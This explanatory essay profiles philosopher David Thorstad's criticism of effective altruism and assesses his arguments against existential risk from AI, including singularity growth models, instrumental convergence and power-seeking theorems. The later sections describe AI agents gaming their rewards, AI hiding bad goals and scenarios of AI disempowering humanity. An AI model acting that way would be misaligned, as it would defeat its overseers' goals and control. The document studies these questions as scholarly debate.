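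Other series are about the movement itself. "Billionaire philanthropy" is about why very rich people give, where their money comes from, and how much influence a democracy should let them have. One post discusses "patient philanthropy", in which a foundation holds its money for a long time so that it grows. "Epistemics" is about how effective altruists form their beliefs, including their use of peer review and deference to authority. "Belonging" covers an email about race that the philosopher Nick Bostrom sent in the 1990s and apologised for in 2023, and *TIME* magazine's investigation of sexual harassment in the movement. Thorstad was pleased that he had no reason to add to "Belonging" in 2024.

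Alongside his criticism, he writes a series called "Getting it right" about things that effective altruists do admirably. Some give away much of their income, volunteer for medical trials that put their health at risk, or donate organs to strangers. *Getting it right (Part 4)* (2026) is about effective altruists' attitude to criticism.

### The posts on race science

Thorstad's most disputed series is about "human biodiversity", which he describes as the latest form of race science. He discusses its influence on effective altruism and on neighbouring groups such as the rationalists, an online community interested in reasoning well. He says it has a smaller role in many parts of effective altruism than among rationalists. He also discusses the harm he thinks people do by promoting or debating it.

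Part 2 is about Manifest, a forecasting conference, and Part 3 is about the writer Richard Hanania, who was a guest there. In a later forum comment, Thorstad listed the speakers he considers problematic at each conference from 2023 to 2026.

In Part 4, Thorstad gives a critical history of the popular blogger Scott Alexander's engagement with these ideas. He opens by quoting in full a private email that Alexander allegedly sent, and draws six conclusions from it. When he mentioned the post on the forum that December, a commenter called it "both unfair and unethical". The commenter said Thorstad's case rested almost entirely on an unconfirmed email without its context, and that Alexander had actively opposed much of the discussion of human biodiversity on his blog.

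Thorstad replied at length, denying that the email was almost his whole case and saying that he had left out several other documents because he couldn't confirm them. As far as he knew, Alexander had never denied writing the email, and Alexander had declined to comment when Thorstad asked him. Thorstad had labelled the email "alleged", told readers that he couldn't verify it, and promised to correct any error and apologise publicly. He had also credited Alexander with one of the best-known criticisms of the reactionary movement, but he said that someone can oppose some bad ideas while holding others.

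This answers the charge that Thorstad hid his doubts. It doesn't establish that the email is genuine, and Alexander's silence is weak evidence that it is, since people have many reasons for not discussing a private letter. Another commenter pointed out that the email was circulating before Thorstad used it, so Alexander had already had time to explain it. In the comments on *Human biodiversity (Part 4)*, a reader made the smaller complaint that Thorstad had needlessly misrepresented Project Prevention, a charity that pays drug addicts to accept sterilisation or long-term birth control.

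The first commenter also thought the post undermined Thorstad's credibility on other subjects. David Mathers, who later asked the forum for replies to Thorstad's work on longtermism, disagreed. He mostly shared Thorstad's view of Alexander, but said readers could judge the philosophical arguments for themselves, whatever they thought of the post.

### Two audiences

Many effective altruists admire the blog. A philosopher who posts as mhendric called it the "highest-quality EA criticism I have found" and said it had changed their mind on a handful of issues. But mhendric was disheartened that Open Philanthropy and the careers charity 80,000 Hours seemed to have acknowledged Thorstad's papers briefly and then ignored them. After "Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk", they had expected longtermists to publish new calculations that included background risk, and had seen none.

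Jonas Hallgren, who works on AI safety, liked the blog's good faith but sometimes felt that it passed over longtermists' deeper assumptions, and he asked about arguments that Thorstad hadn't addressed. Thorstad answered that he mostly chooses arguments that can get into top journals and conferences, because academics are sceptical of the rest and answering them does little for his career. This is reasonable for a young academic, but it can leave out the arguments that persuade people. He doesn't follow this rule strictly on the blog, where he wrote several posts about Halstead's climate report.

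Thorstad has the opposite problem with philosophy journals. He says that when leading journals reject his criticisms of effective altruism, it is usually because an editor or referee thinks the views he criticises are too poor to deserve a reply. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected one of his papers on AI partly for fear that a critique might make its targets look more legitimate. In "Mistakes in the moral mathematics", he originally wrote that under many assumptions the value of reducing existential risk would be "far from astronomical". A referee found this too weak, so he wrote instead that under many assumptions short-term projects would do more good than long-term ones.

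He gives a similar reason for not stating how probable he thinks the time of perils hypothesis is. Effective altruists like to see such numbers, but academic referees would object that he hadn't supported his number. This explains the omission that Richard Yetter Chappell complained about, but Thorstad still doesn't give a probability.

### Who paid for his work

The movement has paid for some of Thorstad's projects. On his 2024 CV, Thorstad lists these grants from its organisations:

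| Year | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | Centre for Effective Altruism | $40,000 | Event, with Charlotte Siegmann |
| 2023 | Centre for Effective Altruism | £20,000 | Event, with Bridget Williams |
| 2023 | Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund | $24,460 | Summer diversity programme |
| 2023 | Manifund | $2,000 | Public philosophy (the blog) |

Most of this money was unrelated to criticism. Thorstad chaired GPI's diversity initiative from 2021 to 2023. He ran student workshops with Siegmann in 2022 and with Williams in 2023, the second for members of groups underrepresented in global priorities research. The event grants probably paid for these workshops, since the years and partners match.

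The Manifund grant funded the criticism on Thorstad's blog, which was costing him about $550 a year for web hosting, Twitter and software that reads posts aloud. He asked for $1,000 to cover two years and promised to take no salary from it. He warned donors that if near-term existential risk really is very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born." Within 12 hours, Austin Chen of Manifund gave him twice what he had asked for.

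Chen disagreed with Thorstad about many things but thought Thorstad's work helped "keep EA/longtermist causes honest". He agreed with much of what Thorstad said about peer review but not with his criticism of Wytham Abbey, a manor house near Oxford that effective altruists had bought for conferences. When a colleague asked Chen why he had gone over the target, he admitted that he might have been hasty and would now give $1,000 if there were a convenient way to change it.

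The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on existential risk, later paid for Thorstad's paper "What power-seeking theorems do not show". The paper criticises one of the main arguments that AI threatens human survival.

These grants count against the idea that effective altruists won't tolerate a critic. But $2,000 is a small sum for a funder, as Chen himself said, and paying for criticism is easier than acting on it. Thorstad has made a similar point about Open Philanthropy, which used to commission academic reviews of its better-known reports. He says that some reviews were unenthusiastic and that the organisation didn't always act on them.

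He hasn't depended on the movement for his living, at least since he left GPI. In his request to Manifund, he said the Templeton Foundation was funding his unrelated work through a project on humility in inquiry.

### At Vanderbilt

Thorstad became an assistant professor of philosophy at Vanderbilt in August 2023. In his first term he taught an introduction to philosophy and a graduate seminar on inquiry. In the spring he taught a course on the ethics of AI and an introduction to the philosophy of AI. He became the department's secretary in 2023 and joined the steering committee of the university's Grand Challenge on AI in 2024. He held a faculty fellowship at Vanderbilt's Robert Penn Warren Center for the Humanities in 2024–25.

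He stayed affiliated with Oxford as a senior research associate of GPI. In April 2024 he also became a research associate of the MINT Lab at the Australian National University. The lab still listed him in September 2025, as a research affiliate.

Thorstad's Vanderbilt profile listed him as an assistant professor in April 2026, as did Syndicate's author page in July 2026. The Syndicate page also called him an affiliate of GPI, but GPI had closed a year earlier, so that affiliation must be out of date.

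### Beyond Longtermism

His main project on longtermism at Vanderbilt is a book, *Beyond Longtermism*. Thorstad says that when he arrived at Oxford in 2020, many people thought that consequentialism, totalism and fanaticism led almost inevitably to longtermism. Fanaticism here is the view that a tiny chance of an enormous good can be worth more than a modest good that is certain. Thorstad accepts or is sympathetic to all three views, and he wants to show that someone like him can still reject longtermism. Fanaticism makes this harder, because he can't simply tell longtermists to ignore very small chances of a vast future.

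On the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025, he contrasted his plan with what he calls "one-shot objections", which are meant to expose a single fatal flaw in longtermism. For example, a critic might say that we have only very weak duties to benefit future people, or that the duty to repair injustice always comes first. Thorstad thinks longtermism is plausible enough at first that any single objection able to defeat it would have to rest on a very strong claim, and he is usually sceptical of such claims. So he plans to combine many overlapping objections, each relying on moral and factual assumptions that many people could accept. The book will end with a case for concentrating on the short or medium term.

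A reader could reject one or two of these objections and still find the rest sufficient. But because the objections overlap, Thorstad has to be careful when he combines them. Suppose one argument divides the value of a longtermist project by 1,000, and a second would do the same on its own. Together they divide it by a million only if they are independent. If both rely on later centuries also being dangerous, the second may not reduce the value any further. His papers already overlap in this way. He first raised the problem of background risk in "High risk, low reward" and then used it again as one of the errors in "Mistakes in the moral mathematics", so he can count it only once in the book.

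In March 2026 Vanderbilt University announced an April 4–5 workshop on the manuscript. The speakers were Mark Budolfson and Johan Gustafsson of the University of Texas at Austin, and Emma Curran of Oxford, whose work on longtermism Thorstad had planned to discuss on his blog in 2023. The philosophy department said the book would be the first scholarly monograph to compare longtermism systematically with its leading short- and medium-term alternatives, but did not name a publisher. Thorstad had hoped to start a blog series on the book in 2025, but warned that he might have to delay it to satisfy potential publishers.

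## What does he argue about existential risk from AI, and how do the arguments stand?

Thorstad rarely says how probable he thinks an AI catastrophe is, but he once gave a precise number, when he reviewed a 2021 report by Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith examined whether AI systems that seek power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He divided the danger into six steps, estimated the probability of each given the earlier ones, and multiplied the results. Thorstad was one of a dozen reviewers, most of whom gave estimates for every step. In the table, an "aligned" system is one whose goals match what people want.

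| Step | Carlsmith | Christian Tarsney | Thorstad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powerful AI agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Some misaligned ones seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 40% | 30% |
| This leads to the disempowerment of all humanity | 40% | 50% | 0.5% |
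| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 80% | 98% |
| All six | 5% | 3.5% | 0.00002% |

Thorstad puts the total risk at about one in 4.5 million, more than 200,000 times lower than Carlsmith's estimate. Most of the gap comes from two steps. He thought alignment difficulty was 400 times less likely than Carlsmith did, and disempowerment 80 times less likely. He was more confident than Carlsmith that the technology would arrive, so fast progress in AI doesn't by itself count against his estimate.

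He wanted Carlsmith to be clearer about what kind of planning these systems would do and how much they would need to understand about their situation. He also wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as power, because they would find them useful. He doubted that AI could permanently disempower humanity.

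Other reviewers' totals ranged from 0.4% (Ben Garfinkel) to 65% (Daniel Kokotajlo) and over 77% (Nate Soares), apart from an anonymous reviewer who gave less than 0.001% but may have misread a step. Carlsmith's estimate rose to more than 10% within a year, according to the summary *Power seeking AI and existential risk*. Soares and Kokotajlo worried that splitting a claim into many steps and multiplying their probabilities tends to produce a number that is too low. That can't explain why Thorstad's number is so far from Carlsmith's, since both multiplied the same six steps. The weak point is Thorstad's 0.1%, because the lack of a good argument for a claim is a reason to doubt it, but not enough to be 99.9% sure it is false.

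### How fast could AI improve itself?

Thorstad has given fuller reasons in two papers. One, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, is about the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds humans. Thorstad (2022) called the hypothesis's growth assumptions "implausible" in the abstract of the first version, a GPI working paper. In the version published in *Philosophical Studies*, Thorstad (2024) makes the weaker charge that they are "undersupported", though he still says that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial".

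As Thorstad defines it, the hypothesis is that the general intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate as the systems improve themselves, and that this growth will continue until it causes a discontinuity in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes the claims about growth.

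Suppose intelligence I starts at 1. If it grows at a rate equal to I, it follows the exponential curve eᵗ and reaches about 2.7 at time 1. If it instead grows at a rate equal to I², it follows the curve 1/(1 − t), reaching 2 at time 0.5, 10 at time 0.9 and 100 at time 0.99, and becoming infinite at time 1. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In Bostrom's model, which is of this second kind, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. By comparison, something that doubles every two years takes about 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

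Thorstad gives several reasons for doubt. One is that claims this extraordinary need extraordinary evidence. Another is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and only huge increases in spending kept up Moore's law, the doubling of hardware capacity every two years. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Physical limits matter too, since the transistors in the best chips are only about ten atoms wide.

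Finally, he argues that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. This argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess, for example, each gain of 400 rating points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds.

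David Chalmers argued that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportional increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was that Alan Turing, whose abilities were not so far above the average person's, designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one episode from the start of computing, when easy ideas were still available, can't show that returns will stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent but much worse at designing intelligent systems.

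Bostrom's argument uses a formula:

rate of change of intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets his explosion by assuming that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, which gives a growth rate of I ÷ (1/I) = I². To support this, he supposes that capacity has doubled every 18 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, under a constant research effort. But a chip's capacity isn't the same thing as intelligence, and research effort rose about eighteenfold. The historical record therefore suggests that recalcitrance has gone up, which is the most damaging point in Thorstad's paper.

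### Replies from models of growth

Defenders of rapid growth can accept that ideas get harder to find. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how, using a standard equation from economics:

rate of change of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

Thorstad is right that AI researchers can't eliminate diminishing returns, but he doesn't show that diminishing returns would outweigh the growth in the number of researchers. In a model where the efficiency of AI software, A, grows at a rate proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), L is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra researchers help, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware C, then L = C × A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). With λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.3, so A becomes infinite in finite time even though ideas keep getting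 harder to find. With the same λ and β = 1, the exponent is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Tom Davidson and a co-author reply more broadly to recent critics. They distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis, and argue that the weak one is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also use empirical estimates of how progress responds to research, but these are imprecise. Growth becomes explosive if the true value is above 1, and one estimate has a 90% interval from 0.82 to 2.42. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that running two copies of one AI is not like hiring two researchers, who bring different ideas, training and backgrounds. Davidson's co-author answered that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, and that a company that keeps hiring has to take weaker candidates. The commenter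 accepted that a few copies of a talented researcher would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a whole company of them would share the same blind spots.

Some of the mathematics supports Thorstad. Ord points out that a singularity requires the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build to shrink towards zero. He finds this unlikely because training takes months and some experiments can't be rushed. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) proves for one growth model that *any* fixed delay removes the singularity. But growth in that model is still enormous, because the exponent of A is eventually multiplied by λ/β after every delay. If that ratio is 1.5, a system that has improved a hundredfold will have improved about a thousandfold one delay later, and more than five-millionfold after three.

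Ord also notes that if AI made research ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress. That would create many of the same dangers without a singularity. So Thorstad may well be right about Bostrom's curve without having shown that AI is safe. He accepts that people can argue for existential risk without the singularity hypothesis, but says they then have more to prove. If AI improves more slowly, rivals and governments have more time to respond. If its powers are less extraordinary, it is harder to see how it could destroy humanity. If the danger is further away, there is less reason to act now.

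On his blog, Thorstad has also examined *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others in which AI soon takes over AI research. In Part 20 of "Exaggerating the risks", he discusses the "benchmarks and gaps" method behind the scenario's timeline, which estimates when AI will master a set of research tasks, then adds time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

AI already does some of the work of AI research. Ord lists what he calls minor examples: researchers have used it to find better methods for training neural networks, design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, help write the code for new systems and run experiments. This slightly weakens Thorstad's point about urgency, since systems that help to build their successors already exist.

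The examples don't show that intelligence is growing at a rate like I², or that any acceleration will last through many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's objection to Chalmers applies here too, and Ord agrees that growth over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Ord finds it plausible that growth would speed up while AI takes over more of the research, continue at a fast exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and later level off. A few years of acceleration would be equally consistent with that course and with Bostrom's.

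### From useful power to catastrophe

However fast AI improves, the argument for catastrophe also needs a reason to think it would take power from people. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the usual reason runs together three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
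- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. So Goal Realization doesn't imply Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid but very few want to rule the world, so Goal Pursuit doesn't imply the catastrophic version either.

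Thorstad's demand for a claim about a wide range of agents seems too strong. Carlsmith could answer that one of his steps requires only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power. If companies deploy millions of agents, a small minority could be enough. Carlsmith would still need to show that this minority could defeat everyone else.

Thorstad calls the usual argument for AI takeover the argument from misalignment: companies will deploy misaligned agents, and misaligned agents will want to take over. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that it outweighs any harm to people.

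Researchers have found real examples of AI learning the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad says these systems were very simple, whereas language models understand what people mean. He tested this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run trials. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It replied that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and prevent suffering.

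This shows that GPT-4o understood the moral problem, which is a good answer to Russell's story as he tells it. But many people who worry about misalignment expect advanced AI to understand human values and doubt that it will act on them. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about what it would do. Thorstad has reason to accept this, since he says that a system with bad goals would have an incentive to hide them.

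Thorstad's argument is stronger when he says that no known example of an AI learning the wrong goal comes close to what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. But the agents with the bucket and the keys were far too weak to disempower anyone, so we can't infer from cases like theirs what more capable systems would do.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They model an agent that moves between states, each of which gives a reward, and define the power of a state s as

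Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the total reward from the best plan that starts at s, and R(s) is the reward for already being at s. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is an average over the rewards the agent might have. Power here means roughly how well an agent could do from s onwards, on average across those possible rewards.

Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in one of two states. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, and in four of them the best outcome is in the room. If the room had 99 states, this would be true of 99% of the assignments. Turner and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which implies that most ways of rearranging an agent's rewards favour avoiding shutdown. They conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at other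 agents' expense.

Thorstad objects that the theorem is only about shutdown, and that the rest of the argument relies on the conjecture. An agent that wants to save the whales would also want to be in a good position to achieve its goals, but that doesn't require it to disempower anyone. He also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it. Either this would be an easy way to make AI safe, or a clever agent would see that all of Dreamland's states are much the same. In that case, we can learn little about what the agent will do by counting states.

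His best objection is that rearranging an agent's rewards is a poor way to learn what values it is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he had an even chance of turning out that way. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements in which he does something terrible, without making him any more likely to have terrible values. An agent's likely values depend on how it comes to have them, and Turner and colleagues' model leaves out training.

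Later work, including a 2023 paper on trained agents by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, extends the theorem. Thorstad says many of his remarks should apply to such extensions, but he doesn't go through the extensions themselves. Even if he is right about all of them, his objection makes training the main question, and his evidence about training is limited.

An earlier version of his paper was called "What power-seeking theorems do not show", and he posted the current version in June 2026. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected his work on these theorems. On the forum, Thorstad quotes the editor, who described the arguments Thorstad was criticising as a mixture that included "silly napkin-math" and "speculative metaphysics", and said that most were cases of computer scientists doing bad philosophy of mind. The complaint was about those arguments, so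 it gives no reason to think Thorstad's criticisms of them are wrong.

### How low can the probability be?

Someone could accept all of these criticisms and still think even a small chance of catastrophe from AI is worth a lot of effort. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill put the chance that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would prevent an AI catastrophe at no less than one in 100,000. Based on the numbers in Thorstad's review, the total risk from power-seeking AI by 2070 is about 45 times smaller than that chance.

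But few people should be certain that his numbers are right. Suppose someone is 99% confident in Thorstad's estimate and 1% confident in Carlsmith's original 5%. Their overall estimate is then about 0.05%, more than 2,000 times Thorstad's. This is the "nontrivial probability gambit" again, and in *Epistemics (Part 10)* Thorstad applies his criticism of it to claims about AI as well as to the time of perils hypothesis. He compares the gambit to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward is a reason to believe in God. One objection to the wager is that anyone can name another god who punishes believers.

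The comparison is less convincing for AI than for invented gods. Carlsmith argued for each step at length, and most of the reviewers who criticised his report still gave estimates of the risk thousands of times higher than Thorstad's. They could all be wrong, and people who agree to review such a report may be unusually worried about AI, but their estimates are a reason to think the chance that Thorstad's critics are right is more than negligible.

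In the comments on that post, Richard Yetter Chappell says that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Thorstad has called the idea that superintelligent AI might make humanity much safer "gag-inducingly counterintuitive", which Yetter Chappell considers a failure of imagination. Yetter Chappell is right that very low probabilities need support too. Thorstad's papers give good reasons to doubt several arguments for an AI catastrophe, but they don't come close to supporting a probability of one in 4.5 million.
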